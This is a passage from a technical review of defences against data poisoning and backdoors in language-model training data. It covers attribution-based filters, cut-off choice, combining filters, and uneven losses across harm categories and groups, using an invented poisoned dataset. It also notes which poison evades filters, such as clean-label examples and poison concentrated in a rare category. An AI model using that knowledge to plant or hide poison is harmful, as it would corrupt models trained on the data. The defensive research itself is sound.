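|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The Mistral result is impressive because the harmful answers contained no code. But the connection was clear only after the model had learned the bad behaviour. Before that, the Qwen score was barely better than guessing and the Mistral score was worse, so the method would have been little use for screening this data in advance. It could help a developer who has trained a model, noticed a problem and wants to find the cause.

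The developer would also need to compute the gradients with the right model. When the researchers used the fine-tuned Qwen model to compute the gradients of Mistral's harmful answers, the AUC fell to 0.247. A filter that removed the highest-scoring samples would then have removed mostly secure code. SafeTulu did transfer between models, perhaps because its targets were a broad set of harmful answers, which more directly match data that weakens refusals.

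### Building the target from the suspect data

A developer without a suitable set of bad answers may be able to find one in the training data. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this with DABUF, a method they describe in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*. They mixed either 97 or 65 harmful examples and more than 100 safety examples into about 41,600 ordinary chats. Llama Guard flagged fewer than 200 examples, people discarded the false positives, and the confirmed examples became the target. DABUF then ranked the whole dataset by cosine similarity to the target's gradient.

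The researchers first tried using the model's own harmful answers as the target. This worked less well because most words in a long harmful answer are ordinary, and their gradients outweigh those of the few harmful words.

After removing the 100 highest-ranked examples, the researchers trained the models again. In one test with Llama 3, WildGuard caught 89% of the harmful examples and DABUF caught 86%, but the attack success rate (ASR) was 15% after WildGuard and 5% after DABUF. DABUF may have removed the examples that did the most damage. The test had only 20 requests, so three attacks succeeded after WildGuard and one after DABUF. DABUF also gave the lowest ASR in the other three combinations of model and dataset. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, likewise reports that removing the top 30 examples by gradient score made models safer than removing WildGuard's top 30.

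DABUF still depends on the classifier to find the first few harmful examples. If Llama Guard flags none of the poison, as happened with the harmless-looking sets in Li, Chen and colleagues' tests, DABUF has no examples to use as its target.

### Learning which examples conflict with safe ones

*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives every training example a weight and adjusts the weights so that a model trained on the weighted data also fits a separate set of safe answers. In the full version, one copy of the model trains on the weighted data and the safe answers, and a second copy trains only on the weighted data. If the first copy fits an example worse than the second does, the example probably conflicts with the safe answers, and its weight is lowered. The main experiments used a version that needs less memory because it omits the second copy.

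The researchers mixed 90,000 ordinary examples with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones and kept the 80% with the highest weights. They then had GPT-4 compare each model's answers to harmful requests with those of a model trained on all the data. The SEAL version of Llama 3 won 69% of these comparisons, against 56% for a model trained on a random 80% of the data. The task was easier than most real ones because the safe answers came from the same collection as the ordinary examples.

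SEAL's advantage disappeared when the researchers kept much less data. In tests on another model, keeping SEAL's top 20% raised the safety score by about 14 points, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 15. Training the selector took 14 to 20 hours, compared with 16 hours for ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset. A developer can reuse the resulting weights, but only for the same dataset.

### Computing costs and the choice of target

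GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a 7-billion-parameter model, so the invented dataset of 100,000 examples would take about half an hour to an hour and a half on one chip. GraCeFul compares examples in pairs, and that dataset has about 5 billion pairs. At SimpleLoRIF's speed on Tulu 3, the 410 million pretraining documents that O'Brien and colleagues filtered would take roughly 3,500 chip-hours, and longer documents would take more. That may be affordable for a large developer, but none of these studies tested its method on pretraining data.

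Computing a gradient also requires access to a model's weights. Customers of a closed fine-tuning service don't have them, so they would have to use an open model as a stand-in. This worked for SafeTulu, but the insecure code tests show that it can fail badly.

Of these methods, only GradSentry and GraCeFul need no examples of good or bad behaviour, and both have been tested mainly on backdoors with one fixed response. What the other filters can find depends on the examples they are given. A filter given harmful answers as its target would probably miss the "blue heron" backdoor, as LARF and DataShield would. But a developer who had seen one "cabbage" reply in a log could use that request and reply as the target and search for the training examples that caused it. To find the kettle reviews, the developer would likewise have to suspect that the model favours the brand. Even then, each review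 may change the model so little that its score barely stands out.

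## Choosing the cut-off and treating flagged examples

Most of the filters described so far give each example a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which examples are flagged. A good ranking is of little use with a bad cut-off. On one of the middle layers, *GradSentry* had an F1 score of only 18.18%. The best possible cut-off would have raised it to 95.37%, but finding that cut-off required knowing which examples were poisoned.

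### Removing a fixed share

The simplest rule is to remove a fixed share of the data, starting with the highest scores. In *Data to Defense*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024) tried removing 20% and 50% of a fine-tuning dataset. A fixed share is reasonable for safety-degrading samples because no sharp boundary separates them from other harmless-looking examples. It also makes filters easier to compare, since each leaves a dataset of the same size.

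It suits planted poison much less well. If a filter removes a share q of the data, and a share π of the data is poisoned, then

recall ≤ q / π and precision ≤ π / q

Removing 20% of the invented dataset means removing 20,000 examples to catch at most 500 poisoned ones. Precision therefore can't exceed 2.5%, and at least 19,500 of the removed examples are clean.

Removing too small a share of the data leaves poison behind. In one *TraceGuard* test, an attack called BadCLIP++ had poisoned 20% of a set of captioned images. Removing 5% of the set could catch a quarter of the poison at best, and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 97.6%. TraceGuard's rule, which uses the data to estimate how much to remove, removed 20.07% of the set, including all the poison, and lowered the ASR to 4.0%.

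Another comparison in the same paper provides only limited evidence about the cut-off. Across five attacks, removing a fixed 5% of the data left the ASR between 59% and 100%, while TraceGuard left it at 3.2% or less. But for at least two of those attacks, TraceGuard also removed 5%, so the improvement there came from picking different examples. Knowing the exact amount of poison also doesn't make up for a poor ranking. When half of a dataset was poisoned, removing the top-ranked half caught 50.8% of the poison, about as much as removing half at random.

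### Setting the cut-off on verified clean examples

A developer with a reference set can instead choose an acceptable clean removal rate, score the verified clean examples, and set the cut-off so that the filter would remove only that share of them. For a rate of 1% with 1,000 clean references, the cut-off is the tenth-highest score. This limits the loss of clean data however much poison there is. If the 100,000 examples contained no poison, the filter would remove about 1,000 of them.

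With fewer references the limit is much looser. Suppose there are only 100, and the cut-off is the highest score among them. The clean removal rate will average about 1%, but the chance that it exceeds some rate t is

(1 − t)<sup>100</sup>

For t = 3%, this gives about a 5% chance of losing more than 3% of the clean data, or nearly 3,000 examples in the invented dataset. A single high-scoring poison among the references would also raise the cut-off and let other poisons through. If the references leave out a harm category, the filter may remove far more than 1% of that category, which is one argument for a separate cut-off in each category.

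Setting the cut-off at a percentile of clean scores controls how many clean examples are removed, but not recall, the share of poisoned examples caught. *TraceGuard* tested individual measures of suspicion with the cut-off at the 95th percentile, which fixes the clean removal rate at 5%. One measure, based on whether an example's image and its text have similar neighbours, caught 90% of the poison from one attack but only 9% from another. Estimating recall requires examples known to be poisoned, and the estimate holds only for attacks similar to the ones that produced those examples.

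### Reading the cut-off from the scores

GradSentry sets the cut-off in the valley between two peaks in the scores, which works well if poisoned examples score much higher than clean ones. This rule also adapts to the model. The best cut-off varied from about 0.70 for Qwen2.5 and Mistral to about 0.80 for Vicuna, so a number copied from one model could be wrong for another.

The second peak is harder to find when poison is rare. In the invented dataset, the highest-scoring 1% of clean examples would number 995, about twice the number of poisons, and could easily hide the peak. GradSentry's fallback of 0.7 is lower than the best cut-off for several of the models tested, so it removes more clean data than necessary. On four datasets with no poison, GradSentry still kept 97.2% of the examples on average, compared with 79.4% for GraCeFul and 73.4% for CUBE. A loss of 2.8% would be 2,800 examples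 out of 100,000.

TraceGuard's rule did worse with small amounts of poison. At each of the four rates tested below 5%, it missed all the BadCLIP++ poison while removing 10% of the data. It also removed 5% to 20% of the data in collections that contained no poison. Recall didn't always improve with more poison. With another attack, it fell from 100% to 3.4% when the poisoned share rose from 10% to 20%.

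A developer who uses an automatic cut-off should therefore first test it on examples verified as clean. If it would remove 10% of those, the developer has no reason to trust it on the rest of the data.

### Why most flagged examples may be clean

Suppose a filter removes 455 of the 500 poisons in the invented dataset and 830 of the 99,500 clean examples. Its recall is 91% and its clean removal rate is 0.83%. Yet it removes 1,285 examples in all, and only 455 of them, or 35%, are poisoned. With N poisons, C clean examples, recall r and clean removal rate f, precision is

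P = rN / (rN + fC)

If there were only 50 poisons, the same filter would catch about 45 of them and still remove 830 clean examples.

| Poisons in the data | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 455 | 830 | 35% |
| 50 | about 45 | 830 | about 5% |
| 0 | 0 | 830 | 0% |

The filter is equally good in every row. In the second row, a developer who banned contributors because the filter flagged their examples would be wrong about 19 times in 20.

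The same arithmetic affects cut-offs chosen to maximise the F1 score on a labelled test set. If half the test set were poisoned, this filter would have 99% precision, and there would seem to be little reason to make it stricter. The chosen cut-off suits the real data only if a similar share of that data is poisoned, and that share is usually unknown.

The cut-off also has to meet the developer's target for how many poisoned samples may remain. This one leaves 45, which is acceptable if the attack needs more than 100 to work, but too many if the developer has set a limit of 10.

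### Combining filters

A developer with two filters can remove everything that either one flags (the union) or only what both flag (the intersection). The union has higher recall than either filter alone, or at least no lower, and it removes more clean data. The intersection lowers both. If the two filters make their mistakes independently, their recalls combine as follows, and so do their clean removal rates:

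union: 1 − (1 − r<sub>1</sub>)(1 − r<sub>2</sub>)

intersection: r<sub>1</sub> × r<sub>2</sub>

The table shows the result for two filters that each perform like the one above.

| Rule (invented data) | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One filter | 455 | 830 | 35% |
| Either filter | 496 | 1,653 | 23% |
| Both filters | 414 | 7 | 98% |

Real filters are rarely independent. Two filters that both react to alarming words will flag many of the same safety examples and miss the same kettle reviews. The union would therefore gain less recall than the table shows, and the intersection would remove more than 7 clean examples. Having a judge review only the examples that a first filter flags is also an intersection.

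The union makes sense when missing poison is a greater worry than losing clean data. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a version of it on harmful web text, scoring each document with two classifiers and using the higher score. To limit the loss of clean data, a developer can split the total allowed loss between the filters. If each of two filters removes at most 0.5% of the clean data, the union removes at most 1%, however their mistakes overlap.

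Averaging the filters' rankings is riskier. An example at the very top of one ranking and in the middle of five others has an average percentile of only about 58. In *TraceGuard*, averaging six rankings left the attack success rate between 24% and 100%, even though it removed as many examples as the full method. The full method instead counts how many of its rankings place an example in the top 10%. It may find several suspicious groups but removes only one, because merging groups with different patterns could remove unrelated clean examples. As a result, it may miss a second attack.

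The developer could also combine the two rules by deleting the 421 examples that both filters flag and holding the other 1,728 for review. About 82 of those would be poisoned.

### Deletion, review and correction

Deletion is the default because it needs no further judgement about the example. But it can make the model less accurate even when the filter is right. In two *TraceGuard* tests, removing every poisoned example and nothing else reduced accuracy on ordinary images from about 90% to about 70%. Presumably the model had also been learning something useful from the poisoned examples.

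Human review can save clean examples that the filter flagged. Reading all 1,285 flagged examples at a minute each would take about 21 hours, which is manageable. But reviewers can also return poisoned examples to the dataset. If they missed 86% of the 455 poisoned examples here, about the rate at which Zeng and colleagues' annotators missed altered images, they would return about 391, and recall would drop from 91% to 13%. Reviewers should therefore see why the filter flagged an example, such as 40 similar reviews from the same account, and they should leave an example out when they are unsure.

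If only the label or answer is wrong, a developer can correct it, but this doesn't work for clean-label poison, which has no wrong label. *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (Mithsara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to correct labels in data from wearable sensors, where an attacker might have changed "walking" to "sitting". An earlier version of the method, which gave the model no examples to learn from, was better at detecting poisoned samples than at repairing them. In fine-tuning data, a developer can replace a harmful answer with a refusal, which turns the poisoned sample into a safety example.

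### Rewriting the text

Rewriting examples is more ambitious. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on data in which 10% of the examples were openly harmful. They left those examples in place and rewrote ordinary ones, equal to 5% of the dataset, so their results are easy to misread as evidence for rewriting harmful examples.

To do this, they collected more than 500 safety-related words and phrases from research papers and had GPT-4o work them into the text. They discarded any version that had become more than 10% less helpful, kept the three that were least predictable to the model being protected, and repeated the process. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, with helpfulness scored from 1 to 5.

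| Treatment | Safe answers to harmful requests | Helpfulness on ordinary requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 15.2% | 3.74 |
| Remove the 20% with the highest perplexity | 34.7% | 3.61 |
| Remove the 50% with the highest perplexity | 51.2% | 3.39 |
| Add ordinary safety examples | 82.7% | 3.62 |
| Include rewritten text | 83.6% | 3.80 |
| Use rewritten text before, during and after this training | 99.2% | 3.91 |

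Removing 20% could in principle have caught all the harmful examples, but perplexity was a poor way to find them. Including rewritten text worked far better than this filtering, but hardly better than adding ordinary safety examples. On another model, Mistral 7B, adding safety examples led to 84.5% safe answers, compared with 72.2% for including rewritten text. Without the added phrases, the 99.2% in the last row fell to 52.6%.

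The experiment shows that safety-minded text can outweigh openly harmful examples. It doesn't show that rewriting a poisoned example makes it harmless, and some poison survives paraphrasing. Liu and colleagues also didn't test backdoors with a secret trigger.

### Masking the harmful part

Sometimes only a few words of an example are harmful. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested two ways of filtering individual tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads the unwanted tokens, but training ignores how well it predicts them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never reads them. Removal is more thorough but leaves gaps in the text.

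They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed medical tokens, the largest model only reached a level on medical text that a model trained on unfiltered data could reach with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. For the same damage to medical knowledge, token filtering also did less harm than document filtering to the related subject of biology.

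Filtering individual tokens requires a classifier that can pick them out, and even a few more labelling errors made the filtering much less effective. Lowering the cut-off can make up for a weak classifier, because it removes nearly all the unwanted text and leaves enough of the rest for a large model to learn from. However, lowering it also made the models worse in general.

Rathi and Radford didn't test planted poison, but masking would suit some of it. In the *GradSentry* attacks, for example, masking the invitation to click a malicious link would keep the correct answer before it. However, most poison filters score whole examples and can't locate the harmful part, and some poison, like the kettle reviews, has no harmful part to mask.

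### Keeping harmful text with added context

Maini and colleagues argue that deleting harmful text also discards useful information, such as accounts of historical atrocities. They had a language model rewrite such text with explanations and warnings, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lessons. A web page showing a postcard of a lynching, for instance, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned the most harmful text into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. They also inserted a tag marking harmful passages during training.

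Together, these measures reduced the ASR from 38.8% to 8.4%, although the model also refused somewhat more harmless requests. The measures included filtering and a way of generating text that steers away from the harm tag, so the reduction can't be credited to added context alone.

The harmful text in that project was ordinary web content. With planted poison, preserving information could leave the poison in the data. A model asked to rewrite the kettle reviews safely while keeping their factual content would detect nothing unsafe and would probably keep the praise for the brand.

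## How removal changes the balance between content categories

The filter in the previous section removed 455 of the 500 poisoned samples in the invented dataset, along with 830 clean examples. If all 830 were safety examples, the filter removed 8.3% of the 10,000 safety examples. This loss looks more serious when counted by harm category than as a share of all safety examples.

| Harm category (invented data) | Poisons before | Poisons removed | Poisons left | Safety examples before | Safety examples removed | Safety examples left |
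|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Violence | 200 | 190 | 10 | 4,000 | 200 | 3,800 |
| Hate | 150 | 141 | 9 | 3,000 | 150 | 2,850 |
| Fraud | 100 | 90 | 10 | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Self-harm | 30 | 24 | 6 | 600 | 240 | 360 |
| Privacy | 20 | 10 | 10 | 400 | 40 | 360 |
| Total | 500 | 455 | 45 | 10,000 | 830 | 9,170 |

The filter deleted more safety examples about self-harm than about violence, although the dataset had nearly seven times as many about violence. It missed half of the poisoned examples in the privacy category.

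### What to compute for each category

Poison recall and the clean removal rate can be calculated for a single category in the same way as for the whole dataset. The residual share of poison is then the poisoned fraction of the examples left in that category. A fourth useful measure is the category's share of all safety examples before and after filtering.

| Harm category (invented data) | Recall | Clean removal rate | Poison share before | Poison share after | Share of safety examples before | Share of safety examples after |
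|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Violence | 95% | 5% | 4.8% | 0.26% | 40% | 41.4% |
| Hate | 94% | 5% | 4.8% | 0.31% | 30% | 31.1% |
| Fraud | 90% | 10% | 4.8% | 0.55% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Self-harm | 80% | 40% | 4.8% | 1.6% | 6% | 3.9% |
| Privacy | 50% | 10% | 4.8% | 2.7% | 4% | 3.9% |
| All categories | 91% | 8.3% | 4.8% | 0.49% | 100% | 100% |

The overall rates are weighted averages, and violence and hate account for 70% of the weight. If the filter had missed all 20 poisoned privacy examples, its overall recall would still have been 89%. Losing 40% of the self-harm examples adds only 2.4 percentage points to the overall clean removal rate.

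Every category started with one poison for every 20 safety examples. If a category has N poisons and C safety examples, and the filter's recall there is r and its clean removal rate f, the ratio of poisons to safety examples afterwards is

(N / C) × (1 − r) / (1 − f)

This gives one poison per 380 safety examples for violence and one per 60 for self-harm. The self-harm ratio is partly due to the lost safety examples. If the filter had removed only 5% of them, the six remaining poisons would have amounted to one per 95. By the same formula, filtering makes a category more contaminated whenever f is larger than r.

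Between 6 and 10 poisoned samples remain in each category. If a backdoor needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned samples, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, privacy is at no greater risk than violence. If all 45 remaining samples share one trigger, they all count toward that number. The poisoned share of a category matters more when poisoned and safety examples teach opposite answers to the same kind of request. Reporting both the number and the share is safer.

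The same share of poisoned samples may also do more damage in some categories than in others. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image generators responded strongly to nudity and sexual content in their training data but barely to hate and self-harm, which depend more on context. Language models might respond differently, since text can state a hateful idea outright.

After a real cleaning, a developer doesn't know the recall in any category, but can calculate each category's removal rate for poisoned and clean examples together if they assigned categories before filtering. Here the rate is 9.3% for violence, 9.2% for hate, 13.8% for fraud, 41.9% for self-harm and 11.9% for privacy. These rates suggest a problem with self-harm, but privacy looks ordinary even though it ends up with the highest share of poison. Finding the privacy problem requires known poisons from that category, and a small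 number gives only a rough estimate of recall. If a filter catches 10 of 20 test poisons, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

### Why some categories lose more

Safety examples discuss the harms they address, some at greater length than others. A good answer about self-harm may discuss the subject and suggest where to get help, while a refusal to help with fraud may be one sentence. A filter that reacts to vocabulary therefore has more words to flag in the self-harm answer.

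Filters that don't rely on vocabulary also remove refusals. Reddy and colleagues' gradient filter deleted a one-sentence refusal of a request about illegal pornography, but kept a longer refusal to help with dogfighting that also suggested legal ways to spend time with dogs. In that data source, the removed examples were 21% shorter on average than the kept ones. This is only weak evidence that a filter might reduce one style of refusal along with one subject.

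Rare categories can also look like outliers. Suppose a filter measures distance from the average safety example, and a model represents the 4,000 violence examples by values near 0 and the 600 self-harm examples by values near 10. The average of all 4,600 examples is about 1.3. An ordinary violence example is about 1.3 away from that average and an ordinary self-harm example about 8.7 away, so a cut-off of 5 would delete the whole self-harm category.

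Lin, Yu and colleagues (*RPP*, 2026) tested how class imbalance affects filters for poisoned images. They shrank nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, added a trigger to some images from the small classes and relabelled those images as the large class. The table averages their results over ten attacks, with the large class either twice or 100 times the size of each small one.

| Filter | Recall at 2:1 | Recall at 100:1 | Clean images flagged at 2:1 | Clean images flagged at 100:1 |
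|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spectral signatures | 43% | 24% | 6% | 8% |
| Activation clustering | 37% | 15% | 18% | 2% |
| RPP | 91% | 71% | 11% | 13% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to the filters' reliance on statistics about whole classes. The largest class dominates those statistics, and the small classes have too few examples to produce reliable ones. Their own filter, RPP, scores each image separately by adding random noise and measuring how much the model's predictions change, on the theory that a trigger keeps them stable. It did better than the other two but also lost recall as the imbalance grew. They used 100 verified clean images to set its cut-off so that it would flag about 5% of clean data, but it flagged more than twice that on average.

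Class imbalance sometimes made filtering counterproductive. On handwritten digits with a 100:1 imbalance, the ASSET filter flagged 33% of the poison and 53% of the clean images, so deleting what it flagged would have raised the share of poison. But activation clustering flagged fewer clean images as imbalance grew, so a rare class doesn't always lose more clean data. The study reports these rates only for the whole dataset, so they don't show how much each small class lost.

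### Detectors that know some harms better than others

A content filter can only recognise the kinds of harm its developers gave it examples of, and existing safety datasets cover some harms far better than others. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared ten datasets that researchers use to test whether models refuse unsafe requests. They merged the datasets' categories into one scheme of 44, had GPT-4 sort the requests into it, and reviewed by hand those that didn't fit. Fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes were among the most common subjects. There were only about a third as many requests about self-harm as about fraud, and few that would expose personal information.

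Xie and colleagues wanted only ten requests per category for a balanced test, but after they removed duplicates and poor examples, many categories had too few and they had to write more. These shortages were in test sets, so they don't prove that training sets have the same gaps. They are also a problem for anyone cleaning data, because a test with few self-harm requests may barely detect the damage a filter does to that category.

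A more recent dataset for models that handle images and text is also uneven. Of the 528,916 requests labelled in *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), 14,553 concern physical harm and 3,103 concern radicalisation.

Guard models such as Llama Guard also perform unevenly. *SalamahBench* (2026) tested four of them on Arabic responses. One caught 92% of the unsafe responses about suicide and self-harm, while the other three caught 5%, 23% and 27%. On privacy, the first caught 92% and the others caught between 8% and 20%. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), which tests guard models against the rules of real platforms, the average F1 score on Instagram's rules was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. *Poly-Guard* suggests that some risks received too little attention during development.

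Disguised requests widen the gap. OpenAI's moderation tool blocked only 46% of the harmful medical queries in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), with almost no false alarms. The paper suggests that the tool's training data contained too few harmful medical requests that looked innocent. A developer who used such a tool to filter training data would lose few clean medical examples but leave much of the medical poison in place, as with privacy in the invented dataset.

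These weaknesses also affect the category counts if the developer uses a guard model to sort the examples. A model that misses 95% of unsafe self-harm responses cannot give a useful count of what the self-harm category lost. The developer should check a sample from each category by hand and avoid using the same model both to filter and to count, because the count would then omit the same examples the filter missed.

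### Poison concentrated in one category

The invented dataset has about the same share of poison in each category, but an attacker can choose which categories to poison. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2024) points out that when an attacker targets a rare image class, poisoned samples dominate that class.

Suppose all 500 poisons in the invented dataset concerned privacy. They would still make up 0.5% of the data, but 56% of the privacy category. If the filter performed in each category as it did before, its overall recall would drop from 91% to 50%. It would leave 250 poisons alongside 360 safety examples, so 41% of the remaining privacy examples would be poisoned. A filter that looks for outliers might do even worse, since most of the category would be poison.

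A published recall figure therefore applies only to the mix of categories in the test. The overall recall is

r = Σ<sub>c</sub> (N<sub>c</sub> / N) r<sub>c</sub>

where N<sub>c</sub> is the number of poisons in category c and r<sub>c</sub> is the recall there. A developer who knows r<sub>c</sub> can work out the worst case, which is the recall in the weakest category.

### What SafeTulu lost

SafeTulu is the Tulu 3 dataset without the fifth whose gradients best matched those of harmful answers. It shows how unevenly a filter can remove data from a real fine-tuning set. The table compares the share of each data source that this filter removed with the share removed by the LLM judge, which was also set to delete a fifth of the data.

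| Source in Tulu 3 | Removed by gradient filter | Removed by LLM judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hard-coded answers | 54.2% | 87.5% |
| WildGuardMix (safety data) | 41.0% | 44.3% |
| WildJailbreak (safety data) | 39.4% | 32.8% |
| OASST1 and very small sources | 35.8% | 21.0% |
| No Robots | 31.9% | 20.2% |
| FLAN | 22.1% | 17.0% |
| Science tasks | 21.3% | 15.7% |
| OpenMath 2 GSM8K (mathematics) | 19.4% | 15.6% |
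| WildChat | 18.7% | 28.2% |
| TableGPT | 18.7% | 15.7% |
| CodeAlpaca | 17.3% | 15.5% |
| Persona mathematics | 17.2% | 15.6% |
| Aya (multilingual) | 11.7% | 19.2% |
| PersonaHub | 9.2% | 15.5% |
| NuminaMath | 7.9% | 15.4% |

Both methods removed safety data at about twice the average rate or nearly so. A source's share of the dataset changes by the factor

(1 − q<sub>c</sub>) / (1 − q)

where q<sub>c</sub> is the share removed from that source and q is the share removed overall. Under the gradient filter, WildGuardMix's share of the dataset fell by about a quarter (0.590 / 0.8 = 0.74), while NuminaMath's rose by 15%.

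The judge's removal rates for seven unrelated sources, including all three mathematics collections, lie between 15.4% and 15.7%. Reddy and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge responds only to surface content, but a simpler explanation may be that the judge gave whole-number scores from 0 to 5 and the researchers broke ties at the cut-off at random. If the judge scored nearly everything in those seven sources as safe, filling the 20% quota would have meant deleting about 15.5% of the safe examples at random. On that assumption, the judge scored about 34% of WildGuardMix and 20% of WildJailbreak as unsafe, and random deletions to fill the quota account for the rest of their losses.

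Losing so many safety examples did not make the SafeTulu models less safe overall, but filtering stopped helping when it removed too much data. When the gradient filter removed 40% of the data instead of 20%, the attack success rate for Llama 3.2 1B rose to 39.0%, no better than with the full dataset. The judge's results also began to worsen after it had removed 10% of the data, and the researchers suggest that by then it was deleting harmless-looking examples that supported safety.

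However, the table lists data sources, not harm categories. WildGuardMix covers many kinds of harm, so a removal rate of 41.0% could mean that every kind lost about 41%, or that some lost almost nothing and others nearly everything. The rates also don't separate refusals from other examples in the same source. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only general safety. A SafeTulu model could get better at refusing requests about fraud and worse at refusing requests about self-harm while its average still improved. Someone could investigate how the removals were spread across categories by matching each removed example in the published data to the most similar harmful answer in SafeRLHF, which has category labels.

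### A filter with counts for every harm category

*Pragma-VL* (2026), a project on models that answer questions about images, reports counts by harm category. Its filter was designed to select data for training a safer model, not to find poison, so the exact rates don't apply to poison removal. They still show how much a filter's effect can vary between categories. Overall, the filter kept 74% of the examples.

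| Harm category in Pragma-VL | Before | After | Kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual crimes | 7,944 | 7,467 | 94% |
| Identity misuse and impersonation | 1,200 | 1,019 | 85% |
| Privacy invasion and surveillance | 6,750 | 5,522 | 82% |
| Horror and gore | 13,836 | 7,165 | 52% |
| Environmental damage | 14,262 | 5,922 | 42% |
| False information | 4,620 | 1,498 | 32% |

Category size was a poor predictor of the share of examples lost. Identity misuse, the smallest of the 20 categories, kept a larger share than average, while environmental damage, one of the largest, lost more than half its examples. A developer who checked only the rare categories would have missed the loss in environmental damage.

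### Side effects on groups of people

Filters can also change how often a dataset mentions particular groups of people. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters from earlier language-model projects on five samples of web pages, each with about 103,000 documents. They identified the people named in the text and looked up their gender and origin in a database built mainly from Wikidata. The study uses "postcolonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of each group's mentions that each filter removed.

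| Filter | Western women | Western men | Postcolonial women | Postcolonial men |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shutterstock word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier (hate speech) | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
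| Similarity to OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Each of the first five filters, which look for harmful text, removed the largest share from one of the two groups of women. Sexual words explain part of this. The Shutterstock list mostly matched words related to pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common before filtering.

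The last two filters, which select for good writing, removed more mentions of men and were poor at finding harmful text. The OpenWebText filter discarded 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of those that the harm filters had flagged.

The harm filters had little effect on the overall balance. By these figures, Western women made up 17.3% of all mentions before filtering and 17.0% after filtering with the Shutterstock list. The OpenWebText filter changed the balance more, raising their share to about 20%. Filtering could still change the balance much more within a single subject, such as sex education, but the study didn't measure that.

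A filter's developers can cause such effects unintentionally. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, explain that toxicity classifiers tend to flag words such as "gay" because these words often appear in abusive comments. They trained models on web text after removing documents that scored above various toxicity cut-offs, the strictest of which kept only 22% of the documents. The models produced less toxic text, but Welbl and colleagues found that reducing toxicity also made models worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

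### Screening each group separately

If a filter makes errors because it relies on statistics for the whole dataset, a natural remedy is to screen each group separately. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this on simple linear classifiers in *Towards Fair Classification Against Poisoning Attacks*. In one task, which used census records, the classifier had to be accurate while correctly identifying positive cases at similar rates for men and women. The attackers added poisoned samples equal to 10% of the clean data, placed close to the centre of their class so that they would look normal.

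That poison looked less normal when compared only with people of the same class and gender. The researchers' method, RFC, therefore takes each such subgroup in turn and works as follows:

1. Find the direction in which the subgroup's examples vary most.
2. Mark the most extreme examples at each end of that direction as two candidate sets for removal.
3. Retrain the classifier without each candidate set, and test it on verified clean data for both accuracy and fairness.
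4. After trying every subgroup, remove the candidate set whose removal gave the best result, and repeat.

The table shows the results for one version of the attack, in which all the poisoned records were of women. Fairness is 1 minus the difference between the rates for men and women, so 1 is best.

| Defence on census data | Accuracy | Fairness |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 76.9% | 0.966 |
| SEVER (screens all the data together) | 77.8% | 0.945 |
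| RFC (screens each subgroup) | 80.3% | 0.950 |

Accuracy was 81.7% without an attack or a defence, so RFC recovered most of the loss. When the poisoned records were all of men, the attack mainly damaged fairness, which fell to 0.804 without a defence. SEVER raised fairness to 0.937 but lowered accuracy from 79.6% to 77.3%, while RFC raised fairness to 0.952 and accuracy to 80.8%.

The results support screening by group, though Xu and colleagues don't report how many clean examples each group lost. They gave the classes equal numbers of examples because imbalance can affect SEVER. In their second dataset, on criminal reoffending, one ethnic group was much smaller than the others, and they put no poison in it. Their experiments therefore don't show how well the method protects a small group under attack.

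A developer could screen each harm category in fine-tuning data separately, but statistics from a category with 400 examples are much less reliable than those from one with 4,000. If the developer compares examples with verified ones from the same category, as SAGE does with its class-balanced reference set, they don't have to estimate what is normal from the suspect data. RFC's retraining step would take a lot of compute for a language model, because the developer would have to train a new model for every candidate set.

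## Restoring coverage of harm types after removal

The filter in the invented dataset left 360 of the 600 self-harm safety examples. Replacing the other 240 takes work, and some replacement methods give the remaining poison more influence, so it makes sense to ask first whether a model trained on the reduced data would behave any worse. The evidence on this is mixed, and most of it comes from experiments on related questions.

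### Evidence that lost coverage does harm

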